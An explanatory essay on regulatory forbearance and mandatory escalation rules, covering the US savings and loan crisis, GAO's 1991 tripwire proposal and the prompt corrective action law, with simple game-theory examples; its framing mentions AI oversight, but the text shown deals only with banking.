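# Mandatory escalation rules for regulators: what failing banks show and whether AI oversight could use them

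## Why regulators hold back: the US savings and loan crisis

An escalation rule sets out in advance which stricter action a regulator must take when a firm's condition or conduct gets worse. Each step is triggered by a measured fact, such as a missed deadline or a figure in the firm's accounts. The best-known example is prompt corrective action, a 1991 United States law that requires bank supervisors to take set steps as a bank runs short of capital. Such rules limit regulators' discretion over whether, when and how to act. The argument for them is that regulators tend to wait when the choice is theirs. People who design oversight for the developers of advanced artificial intelligence have to decide whether to leave regulators that choice.

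Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to take, or to delay, an action that a firm's condition or conduct calls for. The word does not imply a mistake. Gupta and Misra (1999), in *Failure and Failure Resolution in the US Thrift and Banking Industries*, a survey of research on American bank failures, point out that closing a bank is irreversible, so an insurer that waits preserves the chance of a recovery. The opposite is precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to remove a later temptation to act differently or make it harder to give in to. The American banking troubles of the 1980s were a strong reason to give up the freedom to wait.

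Savings and loan associations, usually called thrifts, took in deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money out as long-term, fixed-rate home mortgages. This worked while interest rates were steady, but when rates shot up around 1980, thrifts had to pay savers more than their old mortgages brought in. The industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a chapter in a history of the 1980s by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits in American banks. The industry's capital ratio, meaning its own funds as a share of its assets, fell from 5.3 percent in 1980 to 0.5 percent in 1982, which left little to absorb further losses before they reached depositors or their insurer. At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were already insolvent,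 meaning they owed more than they owned.

Savers had little reason to worry, because the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) insured their accounts at thrifts up to $100,000 from a fund financed by industry premiums. The FSLIC answered to the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which also chartered and supervised thrifts. A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, while the fund held $6.3 billion.

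The Federal Home Loan Bank Board waited, and it loosened its own measurements to make the delay look justified. It cut the capital it required from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980 and to 3 percent in January 1982. When a thrift sold assets at a loss because interest rates had risen, the Board let it spread the loss over ten years and count the part it had not yet deducted as an asset. A healthy thrift that took over an insolvent one could record the shortfall as "goodwill" and write it off over as long as forty years, up from a limit of ten. By December 1983, goodwill made up 67 percent of the industry's capital as the Board measured it. Many officials thought this was harmless because they believed the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell.

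The Board's new accounting rules also limited its ability to act against failing thrifts, because it based enforcement on the official capital figures. At the end of 1984, 695 thrifts were insolvent if goodwill and other intangible assets were left out, but only 71 were insolvent under the Board's rules.

### Why an insolvent bank gambles

Interest rates did fall, and many thrifts returned to profit in 1983. Waiting was still expensive, because the owners of an insolvent institution stand to gain from delay.

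Suppose a bank has assets worth 98 and insured deposits of 100. If the regulator closes it today, depositors get their 100, the insurer pays the missing 2, and the owners get nothing. If the regulator leaves it open, the owners could stake everything on a bet with equal chances of leaving the assets worth 108 or 80.

| | Assets | Owners receive | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed today | 98 | 0 | 2 |
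| Bet succeeds | 108 | 8 | 0 |
| Bet fails | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Average of the bet | 94 | 4 | 10 |

The bet turns assets of 98 into assets worth 94 on average. The owners still want it because they keep any gain above 100, while the insurer covers any shortfall below it. Their expected gain is 4, and the insurer's expected loss rises from 2 to 10. Owners of a sound bank with assets of 120 would refuse the same bet, which adds 10 or takes away 18, because it would turn their stake of 20 into either 30 or 2, an average of 16. Economists call the insolvent owners' behaviour gambling for resurrection. Depositors have no reason to stop it, since the insurer guarantees their money whichever way the bet goes.

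Thrifts behaved much as in the example. Between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, their assets grew by 56 percent, more than twice the rate at savings banks and commercial banks. The fastest growers paid above-market interest to attract large deposits. Home mortgages fell from 78 percent of thrift assets in 1981 to 56 percent in 1986. A 1982 law let thrifts lend property developers the full appraised value of a project. The FDIC's historians think high-risk development loans were the main cause of failures after 1982, more than the casinos and windmill farms that newspapers reported on.

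Differences in ownership provide good evidence that the chance of a private windfall drove the gambling. Some thrifts belonged to shareholders and others, the mutuals, to their own depositors. If private windfalls were the motive, shareholder-owned thrifts should have gambled more. Gupta and Misra report a study by Benjamin Esty that found that, from 1982 to 1988, these thrifts had more variable profits and put more money into high-risk assets.

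Of the 300 largest thrifts that fell short of their capital requirements in 1979 and stayed open, only 24 percent had recovered by 1989, while 21 percent were still operating independently and 55 percent had failed or merged, according to a study by DeGennaro, Lang and Thomson in the same survey. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, an FDIC study by Curry and Shibut, puts the total cost at $152.9 billion from 1986 to 1995, when the government closed or otherwise resolved 1,043 thrifts. Taxpayers bore $123.8 billion of that and the thrift industry $29.1 billion. The total leaves out interest on the money the government borrowed for the cleanup, because adding interest to principal would count the same cost twice.

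That is about six times the $25 billion of early 1983, but delay does not explain all of the increase. Property markets collapsed in several regions, Congress withdrew tax breaks for commercial real estate in 1986, and regulators chartered more than 200 new thrifts in 1984 and 1985. Studies that isolate the effect of delay find smaller costs. DeGennaro and Thomson compared prompt closure with what happened at 372 thrifts and found that delay added over $16 billion in direct costs, in 1979 dollars. Kane and Yu estimated that each year of forbearance between 1985 and 1989 added roughly $8 billion to the cleanup. Gupta and Misra cite both estimates.

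Forbearance did not always end this badly. The FDIC ran a similar programme for mutual savings banks, which had the same trouble with interest rates, and got better results. The national commission credited the FDIC's sparing use of accounting devices and its limits on the banks' growth. This fits the example above, since a bank that cannot grow has less to bet with. The damage came from both keeping insolvent institutions open and failing to restrict them.

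### The commitment problem

If the Board had announced in 1980 that it would close any thrift on the day it became insolvent, thrift owners probably would not have believed it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives a general economic explanation. It showed that officials who pick the best available action at every moment can end up with a worse result than officials who follow a fixed rule, even if the officials are competent and want only the public good. This happens because other people predict what officials will do and act on it first.

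Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society does best if nobody builds there, but once houses exist, the government's best choice is to build dams and levees despite the cost. Builders know this, so they build the houses, and army engineers then build the levees. If people were sure the government would leave the houses unprotected, they wouldn't build them.

The mathematics is short. Officials choose policies π₁ and π₂ in two successive periods, and private people choose actions x₁ and x₂. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how those actions depend on policy, and S measures how well society does. An official who arrives at period 2 finds x₁ already settled and chooses π₂ so that

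∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The plan that is best from the start has a further term on the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

The factor ∂X₁/∂π₂ is the effect of tomorrow's policy on what people do today. In the flood plain, it is the effect of expected levees on the decision to build. The official in period 2 leaves it out, and cannot really be blamed for that, since the houses are already built. Kydland and Prescott attribute the problem to the lack of any mechanism that makes future officials consider how expectations of their choices affect behaviour now, rather than to short-sightedness.

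Supervision has the same structure, as a small game with invented numbers shows. A firm decides whether to obey a rule, and if it breaches the rule, officials decide whether to enforce it. Officials lose 4 if they enforce, through lawsuits, angry legislators and a loss that shows up in this year's accounts, but only 2 if they are lenient, through criticism and the risk of a worse failure later. The firm gains 3 from a breach if officials let it pass, loses 5 if they enforce, and gets 0 if it obeys.

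The game is solved backwards, starting with the officials' choice after a breach. Enforcement would cost them 4 and leniency 2, so they choose leniency. The firm foresees this and breaches, because it gets 3 from a breach and 0 from obeying. Officials may have sworn beforehand that they would enforce, but the oath changes neither of their costs, so the firm has no reason to believe it.

A rule could raise the cost of leniency, perhaps by requiring officials to publish their reasons every time they fail to act. If the rule adds 3, leniency costs 5 and enforcement 4. Officials will then enforce, and the firm obeys because a breach would cost it 5. None of these costs arise, because the breach never happens. If the rule adds only 1, leniency costs 3, still less than 4, and the firm breaches as before. So the rule has to add more than 2. A weaker rule has no benefit and leaves officials slightly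 worse off than they were without it.

The game treats enforcement as the right answer to every breach, but some weak banks recover. A rule strong enough to move officials will also push them to act in cases where waiting would have been better for everyone. Officials would act without a rule if the cost of enforcing fell below 2, and in the thrift crisis a full insurance fund would have helped to lower it.

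In Martynova, Perotti and Suarez's (2022) model of bank supervision, the supervisor makes a similar comparison, weighing the short-term reputational, political and fiscal damage from stepping in early against the damage from wider financial distress later. Closing the bank in the earlier example saves the insurer 8 on average, but the loss of 2 comes today, under the name of whoever signs the order, while the loss of 10 may come under a successor.

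### Motives for delay

The plainest reason regulators held back was a lack of money. At the end of 1984 the thrift insurance fund was down to $5.6 billion, too little to close even the 71 thrifts that were insolvent under the Board's lenient accounting. By the end of 1986 the fund was insolvent. In 1987 Congress set up a body to borrow for it, which had raised $8.2 billion by August 1989. The Philadelphia Fed's *Closing Troubled Financial Institutions* (1990) cites an estimate by the General Accounting Office, the audit body of Congress, that the fund's deficit had grown to $75 billion by the end of 1988. Curry and Shibut list the funding delays among the causes of the crisis, because regulators could not close insolvent thrifts without money to pay their depositors.

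Senior officials in the Reagan administration opposed any cash spending on the thrifts, and the Treasury and the budget office pressed the Board to use promissory notes and other devices that did not immediately raise the federal deficit. A rule that penalizes forbearance will influence officials who are merely tempted to wait, but officials with an empty fund cannot obey even the strictest order to close a bank until somebody gives them the money.

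Political pressure was the most visible reason regulators held back. When the Board tried to rein in the fastest-growing thrifts from 1984 on, the industry, the administration and key members of Congress fought it, and some of those members had come to see the regulators as "Gestapo-like". The best-known case was Lincoln Savings, a thrift in Irvine, California, owned by a company that Charles Keating ran. Examiners from the Board's San Francisco office had identified losses of $135 million at Lincoln as early as March 1986, according to a congressional chronology in the Los Angeles Times' *Gonzalez Rips Regulators Over Lincoln S&L*. Five US senators who had received large contributions from Keating met those examiners on 9 April 1987 (Los Angeles Times, *Key Events in the Keating Five Case*, 1991).

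In May 1987 the San Francisco office recommended that the government take Lincoln over. M. Danny Wall, who became the Board's chairman that July, rejected the advice. In May 1988 Washington removed the thrift from San Francisco's supervision and ordered a new audit, which led to the same result as the old one (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The government seized Lincoln on 14 April 1989, and its failure eventually cost taxpayers $2.6 billion.

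Nobody can now measure how much the senators contributed to that delay. Wall conceded that he had made mistakes and that lawmakers had spoken to him on Lincoln's behalf, but he testified that "no political figure influenced my decision", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Political Influence in Lincoln Decision, Wall Says*. Regulators in Washington maintained that the first audit was incomplete and in places wrong. The San Francisco staff who had met the senators still made their recommendation a month later, which does not fit a simple story of intimidation. The refusal came from above them, from Wall, who as chairman had the discretion to say no. The case shows less about bribery or bullying than people often suppose, and more about how long one official with discretion can delay a decision that his own examiners think obvious.

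Edward Kane, an economist who saw the crisis coming earlier than most, coined the name "zombie" for an insolvent thrift that regulators allow to keep operating. He blamed this on regulators' concern for their own careers. According to Gupta and Misra's summary of work by Kane and like-minded economists, regulators in the mid-1980s had every incentive to protect their positions, reputations and future prospects, and did so by hiding the industry's condition and leaving taxpayers to cover the losses.

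Supervisors worked in conditions that favoured leniency. Thrifts owned the regional Home Loan Banks, whose presidents acted as their chief supervisors. The Board's own examiners earned $24,775 on average in 1984, against $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and thrifts regularly hired the experienced ones away for much more. None of this shows that a particular official went easy on a thrift to get a job, and underpaid, overstretched examiners might have missed problems for innocent reasons. There is better evidence that officials feared admitting error. L. William Seidman, who chaired both the FDIC and the agency that cleaned up after the thrift failures, recalled in his memoir that the cleanup would need billions more than planned. Asking for the money meant admitting a big mistake, which he called "the most politically unacceptable action of all".

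Regulators sometimes spare a bank because of the condition of other banks. *Too Many to Fail* (Brown and Dinç, 2011) tested this outside the United States, on the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging-market countries between 1994 and 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks. The paper estimated how the chance of such an intervention, for a bank that had survived so far, changed with the health of the country's other banks. Unlike earlier studies, it allowed for the possibility that another bank would buy a weak one before the government acted.

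Governments were readier to act against a failing bank when the rest of the system was sound. When the health of the other banks rose from the bottom quarter of the range to the top quarter, the rate of intervention rose by about 15 to 40 percent. The effect was stronger for larger banks and for governments with large budget deficits, which again suggests that money was a factor. An earlier study by the same pair found that governments in these countries were more likely to close failing banks just after elections than just before them. Brown and Dinç counted only takeovers and closures, since governments tend to keep milder help secret, so some of the banks that seem to have been left alone may have been under quiet supervision. The American thrifts still fit the pattern. At the end of 1986, institutions holding 47 percent of the industry's assets were insolvent or had capital of no more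 than 2 percent.

A rule is hardest to enforce when many firms fail to comply at once. Acting against a single firm means one fight, but when half the industry is in violation, every official who might enforce the rule has a reason to want it suspended.

### GAO's 72 banks and the tripwire proposal

The savings and loan crisis is hard to blame only on a weak agency and an unlucky industry, because many ordinary banks also failed or needed rescue, and their regulators were better paid and more independent than the thrifts' had been. More than 1,600 of these banks closed or needed FDIC money between 1980 and 1994, according to the FDIC's *The Banking Crises of the 1980s and Early 1990s* (1998).

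Bank regulators had also cut back. The number of federal and state bank examiners fell by 14 percent between 1979 and 1984, and examinations fell by more than 30 percent between 1981 and 1985, according to the FDIC's *Bank Examination and Enforcement*. The list of problem banks grew from 217 to 1,140 in the first half of the 1980s. Some problems must have gone unnoticed. The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) looked at cases where regulators had noticed them.

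GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined a random sample of 72 banks that regulators had identified as having capital problems at the start of 1988, with equal numbers from the three federal bank regulators, in San Francisco, Chicago and Dallas. Auditors read the files up to September 1990. At least a year before the sample date, regulators had reported serious problems with loans and other assets in 61 percent of the banks and with earnings in 71 percent. In 38 of the 72 cases, the files showed grounds for stronger action than regulators took. GAO judged that regulators should have taken stronger action in 37 of those 38, because the causes of the trouble remained or because the bank had a record of ignoring earlier orders or repeatedly breaking the rules.

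Twenty-eight banks were already in breach of an enforcement action when regulators passed up a stronger one. They had been in breach for 20 months on average, and for 46 in the worst case. At one bank, for example, examiners found reckless lending in October 1987, but capital was still above 13 percent and the bank had replaced its president, so regulators settled for a resolution by the board of directors. A year later capital was down to 5.84 percent, and the board had not kept its promises. The regulators drew up a cease-and-desist order, which courts can enforce. The bank contested it, and the two sides compromised on a memorandum of understanding, which courts cannot enforce. By January 1990 capital was down to 4.83 percent, the bank had ignored most of the memorandum, and its assets had nearly doubled since the first examination.

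Each of those decisions looks defensible by itself. A thrift's new president deserves a chance, and a compromise is better than a year of litigation. Together, the decisions are the commitment game played out slowly, with officials repeatedly deciding that sending another letter is easier than a fight.

Officials gave GAO mostly mundane reasons for holding back. In 14 cases they mentioned new capital that had recently arrived or that the bank expected, and they did not want to scare off the investors. In nine they thought that an informal step or persuasion would be enough. All three agencies preferred to work with cooperative managers, and one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had deliberately adopted more of this approach in the mid-1980s. Formal actions by the three fell from 814 in 1986 to 411 in 1989, while bank failures stayed high. Headquarters overruled a request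 for stronger action in only one of the 38 cases. The reluctance was therefore mostly local and habitual, and did not require pressure from senators.

Stronger enforcement was associated with better outcomes. Regulators had used the strongest action available to them at 15 of the 22 banks that both rebuilt their capital and fixed the cause of their trouble. They had stopped short of it at 14 of the 20 banks that did neither. The association was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but GAO acknowledged that it could not prove stronger action would have saved the banks that failed to improve. Regulators may have been more lenient with banks that were, or seemed, beyond help, and 72 cases are too few to rule that out. Eleven banks improved their capital without any enforcement action.

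GAO proposed what it called a tripwire system, in which Congress would require regulators to take stronger action as a bank's condition worsened. Action would start well before capital ran out, because capital was a lagging indicator. Bad management led to bad loans, bad loans led to losses, and only then did capital shrink. In GAO's example, if a bank's bad loans and similar assets reached 100 percent of its capital, the regulator would have to require better lending practices by a deadline and limit the bank's growth. At 150 percent, it would be expected to restrict the bank's funding and dividends further. Once capital fell below the minimum, the regulator might have to replace managers. If the bank could not restore its capital in time, the regulator would decide whether to take control of it.

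Regulators could still depart from a prescribed step if they justified and documented the departure. In the game, the rule still works with this escape clause if having to write a justification lowers officials' payoff by more than 2, but not if they can fill in a form and carry on as before.

The agencies agreed that they should act earlier and look beyond capital, but they opposed the tripwires. They doubted that the quality of a bank's management could be quantified, and they wanted to judge banks case by case. The FDIC thought that better guidelines and more vigilance would be enough, and the Federal Reserve feared that more formal orders would make supervision more adversarial. GAO replied that it wanted to reduce discretion, not abolish it. In testimony later in 1991 on Bank of New England, GAO argued that its system would have required enforcement there as early as 1985 and more forceful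 action by 1987, though it was judging its own proposal with hindsight.

The decade's losses did more than hindsight to strengthen the case for tripwires. *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (GAO, 1996) puts the deposit insurance funds' losses in the thrift and banking crisis at more than $125 billion. By the end of 1991, Congress had passed its own version of the tripwires, the law on prompt corrective action. It tied the mandatory steps to capital, even though GAO had found capital to be a lagging indicator.

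## The 1991 US law on prompt corrective action

The economists George Benston and George Kaufman came up with the idea of tying regulators' actions to a bank's capital. They developed it in 1986 and 1987 for a banking project at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and called it structured early intervention and resolution. *Deposit insurance reform in the FDIC Improvement Act* (Benston and Kaufman, 1998) explains that they wanted regulators to treat banks as banks treat their own borrowers. A loan contract often gives the lender more control as the borrower's finances get worse. Insured depositors have no reason to ask for such terms, so the regulator has to impose them.

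Their plan had four zones. Regulators would mostly leave a bank alone if its capital was 10 percent of assets or more. Between 6 and 10 percent they could restrict its growth and dividends if they thought it wise, and below 6 percent they would have to impose harsher restrictions. Below 3 percent they would have to sell, merge or liquidate the bank quickly. Shareholders would get back whatever was left, and owners who believed the bank was worth more could put in new money before its capital fell to 3 percent.

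The earlier example of the gambling bank shows why the restrictions have to start well above the closure line. Its owners could make a bet with equal chances of adding 10 to the bank's assets or taking away 18. With a stake of 3, they would have 13 if the bet succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of 6.5, so they would take it. The bet benefits them on average whenever their stake is below 10. Closing banks at 3 percent limits the insurer's losses, but owners of solvent banks well above that line would still want to gamble. The limits on growth and dividends are meant for those banks.

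Some economists would have preferred to cut back deposit insurance, but Congress was unwilling. Benston and Kaufman's plan left insurance in place and needed no public money. A Senate bill with a version of it failed in 1990. The Treasury recommended capital zones in February 1991, under the name "prompt corrective action", according to *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve Offices of Inspector General. By then bank failures had effectively used up the FDIC's reserves, and in December Congress adopted the zones as part of the FDIC Improvement Act.

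### The five capital categories

Prompt corrective action (PCA) is section 38 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. The law sets up five categories of bank but leaves nearly all the numerical thresholds to the agencies, which originally used three ratios. Two of them divide Tier 1 capital and total capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less than their full value. Tier 1 capital is mainly shareholders' money. Total capital also includes weaker buffers, such as subordinated debt, which a bank repays only after its other debts, and reserves for bad loans. The third, the leverage ratio, divides Tier 1 capital by average total assets, without weighting.

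GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) lists the original levels. After the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies raised the Tier 1 levels and added a ratio for common equity, the part of Tier 1 made up mostly of ordinary shares and retained profits. The new levels took effect in 2015. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Category | Total capital (both periods) | Tier 1, original | Tier 1, from 2015 | Common equity, from 2015 | Leverage (both periods) |
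|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10 or more | 6 or more | 8 or more | 6.5 or more | 5 or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8 or more | 4 or more | 6 or more | 4.5 or more | 4 or more |
| Undercapitalized | below 8 | below 4 | below 6 | below 4.5 | below 4 |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6 | below 3 | below 4 | below 3 | below 3 |

A bank is critically undercapitalized, whatever its other ratios, if its tangible equity is 2 percent of total assets or less. Tangible equity leaves out most intangible assets, including the goodwill that had inflated the thrifts' reported capital. The agencies chose the lowest threshold the law allowed. It had to be at least 2 percent of assets and at most 65 percent of the minimum leverage ratio, which comes to 2.6 percent when the minimum is 4 percent.

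A bank must meet every ratio for a category to belong to it. GAO gives the example of a bank with total capital of 9 percent, Tier 1 capital of 6 percent and leverage of 3.5 percent. Under the original levels, its total capital is high enough for the adequately capitalized category and its Tier 1 capital is high enough for the well capitalized one, but its leverage ratio is below 4 percent, so the bank is undercapitalized. None of its ratios is low enough to make it significantly undercapitalized. The bank falls in the same category under the 2015 levels, though its Tier 1 ratio now only just meets the adequately capitalized level.

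If this bank has assets of $1 billion, its Tier 1 capital is $35 million. It could get back to 4 percent by raising a little over $5 million in new capital or by shrinking its assets by $125 million. The original rules made one exception to the minimum, requiring leverage of only 3 percent from a bank that was not growing fast and had the best overall CAMELS rating. Examiners give these ratings, from 1 to 5, for a bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Such a bank would have passed with the same ratios.

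### Mandatory and optional steps

| Category | Mandatory steps | Optional steps |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | No dividends or management fees that would leave the bank undercapitalized | Treatment as adequately capitalized if the bank is unsafe |
| Adequately capitalized | The same limit on dividends and fees; FDIC permission for deposits that come through brokers | Some of the restrictions on undercapitalized banks if the bank is unsafe |
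| Undercapitalized | A capital restoration plan; a limit on growth; approval for acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business; no brokered deposits | Any of the stronger steps for significantly undercapitalized banks |
| Significantly undercapitalized | At least one stronger step, such as a forced sale of shares; approval for executives' bonuses and raises | Further steps, such as replacing managers or shrinking the bank |
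| Critically undercapitalized | Receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, with exceptions; FDIC limits on the bank's activities, including a ban on major unusual transactions without its approval; no payments on subordinated debt after 60 days | The same further steps as for significantly undercapitalized banks |

The bank in the example generally has 45 days to submit its plan, and the regulator generally has 60 days to decide on it. Regulators may not accept a plan that rests on unrealistic assumptions or would appreciably increase the bank's risk, so the bank cannot try to grow out of trouble as the thrifts did. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will follow the plan. The guarantee covers the capital shortfall, up to 5 percent of the bank's assets, or $50 million in this case. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank's average assets may not grow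 from one quarter to the next.

A bank that does not submit an acceptable plan by the deadline, or materially fails to carry out its plan, faces the same treatment as a significantly undercapitalized bank, even if its capital has not fallen any further.

When a bank is significantly undercapitalized, regulators must take at least one step from a list in the U.S. Code. Three steps are the default unless the regulator decides they would not help: a sale of shares or a merger, limits on dealings with affiliated companies, and a cap on the interest the bank pays depositors. Regulators can also dismiss directors and senior executives who had been in office for more than 180 days when the bank became undercapitalized. The time limit spares managers who arrived shortly before, perhaps to repair the bank. A dismissed manager can appeal, but must prove that staying would materially strengthen the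 bank.

When a bank becomes critically undercapitalized, its regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who sells the bank or winds it up, or a conservator, who runs it temporarily. The regulator can take a different action only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why that action would cost the insurance fund less in the long run. That decision lapses after 90 days, and the regulator must then renew it or appoint a receiver or conservator.

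A stricter deadline applies if the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, in the quarter that begins 270 days after it first became so. The regulator must then appoint a receiver unless the bank is solvent, has kept to its plan, has sound or improving earnings and is reducing its share of bad loans. For this exception, the heads of both the agency and the FDIC must also certify that the bank is viable and that they do not expect it to fail.

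These provisions make leniency less attractive to regulators, as the earlier game between a firm and its regulators requires. Officials can still keep a failing bank open, but they have to give their reasons in writing every three months, and after about a year two agency heads have to vouch for its survival. The FDIC must also consent, which gives a veto to the agency that pays if the bank fails. The veto adds no independent check at the many state-chartered banks that the FDIC supervises itself, because the supervisor and the insurer are the same agency.

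### Acting before capital falls

Congress knew that a bank's capital usually falls late in its decline, so it let regulators act on other evidence too. Under section 38(g), after giving notice and offering a hearing, they can treat a bank as if it were one capital category lower if it is in an unsafe condition or engages in unsafe practices. They cannot use this power to move a bank into the critically undercapitalized category, so a downgrade alone never leads to mandatory closure.

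The other way, section 39, came closer to GAO's tripwires. It required the agencies to write standards for banks' operations and management, for pay, and for the quality of their assets and earnings. Originally, the standards for assets and earnings had to be numerical, and regulators had to take formal action against banks that missed them. Bankers complained of the burden, and in 1994 Congress dropped the numbers and let the agencies issue guidelines instead of regulations, which they did. After that, a regulator who found a breach could choose whether to ask the bank for a plan to correct it. Action was mandatory only if the regulator asked and the bank then failed to submit an acceptable plan or carry it out.

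A trigger also depends on someone measuring what sets it off. The average gap between full on-site examinations had reached 609 days in 1986. The 1991 law required a full examination of most banks at least once a year, and the average gap was down to 373 days in 1992.

### Least-cost resolution and the systemic risk exception

When a bank fails, the law also requires the FDIC to compare the cost of paying off depositors with the bids it receives for all or part of the bank, and to take the option that costs the insurance fund least. Since 1995 the law has barred the FDIC from protecting deposits above the insurance limit if doing so would add to the fund's loss. Lawmakers hoped this would make large depositors watch their banks more closely.

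The systemic risk exception lets the FDIC depart from the least-cost rule if the cheapest option would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend it, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president. In the 1991 version, the FDIC had to recover the cost through a special charge on all insured banks, in proportion to their total assets. Large banks would therefore pay most of the cost of rescuing a competitor, and would have less reason to lobby for it. GAO must review each decision afterwards.

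Benston and Kaufman expected officials to use the exception rarely, if at all. That was a reasonable forecast for a single bank with powerful friends, since no senator could easily persuade two boards, the Treasury and the White House. The procedure protects less well in a panic, when everyone who must approve the exception fears the same thing, as they did in March 2023.

### Reviews after costly failures

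Officials who let a bank deteriorate may have to answer for it later. If a failure causes a "material loss" to the insurance fund, the supervising agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has six months to explain why the loss happened and how the agency applied section 38. The report goes to GAO and the FDIC, and to any member of Congress who asks. The agency must also release it to the public on request, and may not black out passages on the grounds that they reveal its internal deliberations.

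A loss was originally material if it exceeded $25 million or 2 percent of the bank's assets, whichever was greater. In 2010, amid a wave of failures, Congress raised the threshold to $200 million and scheduled it to fall to $50 million from 2014. Inspectors general must also report to Congress twice a year on smaller losses and say whether any of them warrants closer review.

The reviews expose leniency only when a spared bank fails. In the earlier game, a rule had to reduce officials' payoff from leniency by more than 2 to change what they did. A review that would reduce it by 3 reduces it by only 1.5 on average if half of the banks they spare recover, so they would still wait. The written justifications for keeping a critically undercapitalized bank open are probably a stronger deterrent, since officials have to produce them whether or not the bank survives.

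### What the law lost on the way

Benston and Kaufman thought that regulators had weakened their plan twice, first by lobbying Congress and then by writing soft rules. Their biggest complaint was about how the law measures capital. They had wanted it to use market values, meaning what a bank's assets would sell for today. The law told the agencies to develop estimates of market value as far as was "feasible and practical", and the agencies soon decided it was neither.

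Suppose a bank paid 100 for its assets and owes 95, so its books show capital of 5 percent of assets. If interest rates rise and the assets would now sell for 96, the owners' real stake is 1, or about 1 percent of assets. Benston and Kaufman's plan would require regulators to sell or close this bank, but under the law's leverage test it still counts as well capitalized, the top category.

The agencies also set the capital levels low. At the end of 1991, before the banking industry had fully recovered, about 97 percent of banks were already adequately capitalized or better by the new standards. According to GAO, fewer than one in five of the institutions on the FDIC's problem list between 1992 and 1995 were undercapitalized. Several studies in the 1990s concluded that levels this low would probably have had little effect in the 1980s.

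Congress allowed more time before closure and added waivers. It also softened a penalty for the Federal Reserve, which lends to banks that are short of cash. A congressional study had found that 90 percent of the banks that received extended credit from the Federal Reserve in the late 1980s later failed. An early draft of the law made the Federal Reserve share the FDIC's losses on such banks, but under the final version it would lose only a little interest.

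Benston and Kaufman blamed the regulators more than the law. The only number in the statute for classifying banks is the 2 percent minimum for the closure line, and the agencies were free to set every other level higher, improve the measurement of capital and downgrade unsafe banks. Benston and Kaufman read the text fairly, but the law's design was also at fault. Congress wrote the law because it did not trust regulators to act early, yet it let them set most of the capital levels at which they had to act.

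### The case for and against mandatory closure

A fixed threshold for closure also shuts banks that would have recovered, and how much this matters depends partly on what pushed them below it. *Forbearance and Prompt Corrective Action* (Kocherlakota and Shim, 2007) models entrepreneurs who borrow from banks for long projects and pledge collateral. An entrepreneur who runs off with the project loses the collateral, so valuable collateral discourages this. Sometimes collateral values collapse across the whole economy, and the regulator has to decide whether to close the banks that get into trouble. In the model, the best policy is forbearance if such a collapse was sufficiently unlikely beforehand, and prompt closure if it was likely.

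One way to understand the result is as insurance. Suppose keeping banks going through a collapse costs 20, which the system has to earn back in normal years. If a collapse comes one year in twenty, each normal year has to contribute about 1. If it comes every second year, each normal year has to contribute 20, which may be more than the projects earn, so forbearance is worth its cost only if officials rarely need it.

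This is a good argument against closing every weak bank after a rare shock, but it assumes a regulator who wants what is best for society and knows the odds. The thrift regulators of the early 1980s also believed they were waiting out an unusual shock, and an official who wants to delay for worse reasons can always claim the same. The model supports discretion if officials can be trusted to judge how rare a shock is. The history of the 1980s gives little reason for that trust, and without it prompt corrective action makes sense.

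Mandatory closure may also be more severe than it needs to be. Shim's *Dynamic Prudential Regulation* (2011) analyses a bank whose owner can secretly take risks and misreport returns. Because closure is costly, the best rule in this model gives a bank that misses its capital requirement some chance of staying open. If a banker gains 3 from cheating and would lose 10 from closure, for example, a chance of closure slightly above 30 percent is enough to deter cheating, and it destroys fewer banks than certain closure would. But a government would struggle to defend such a lottery. The owners of the closed bank would ask why a similar one stayed open, and a regulator could pass off a favour as luck.

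Shim's result also goes against Benston and Kaufman on how to measure capital. In this model, book values are good enough provided that riskier banks pay higher insurance premiums. The US did not meet that condition in the calm years under the law. GAO reports that 95 percent of insured institutions paid no premium in 2005. A new system in 2007 charged the riskiest banks more, but its basic rate for them was only 40 cents per $100 of deposits, while the FDIC put their expected losses at about a dollar per $100.

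A separate objection is that early intervention may encourage depositors to run. In Schilling's (2018) *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution*, the regulator steps in once withdrawals reach a certain level. The sooner it steps in, the more often depositors run, because they try to withdraw their money before it acts. The model's trigger is withdrawals rather than capital, so the result does not apply directly to section 38. But it suggests that a trigger everyone can see may change behaviour before a bank reaches it, and uninsured depositors have the most reason to withdraw early.

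### The record up to 2007

Early reviews found that regulators used the law unevenly. *FDICIA After Five Years* (Benston and Kaufman, 1997) reports that the FDIC's inspector general looked at 43 undercapitalized banks between December 1992 and July 1994 and found that the agency had not used its new tools at about a third of them. Benston and Kaufman were also unimpressed that the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller's office had issued formal prompt corrective action directives to only 8 of 61 undercapitalized banks.

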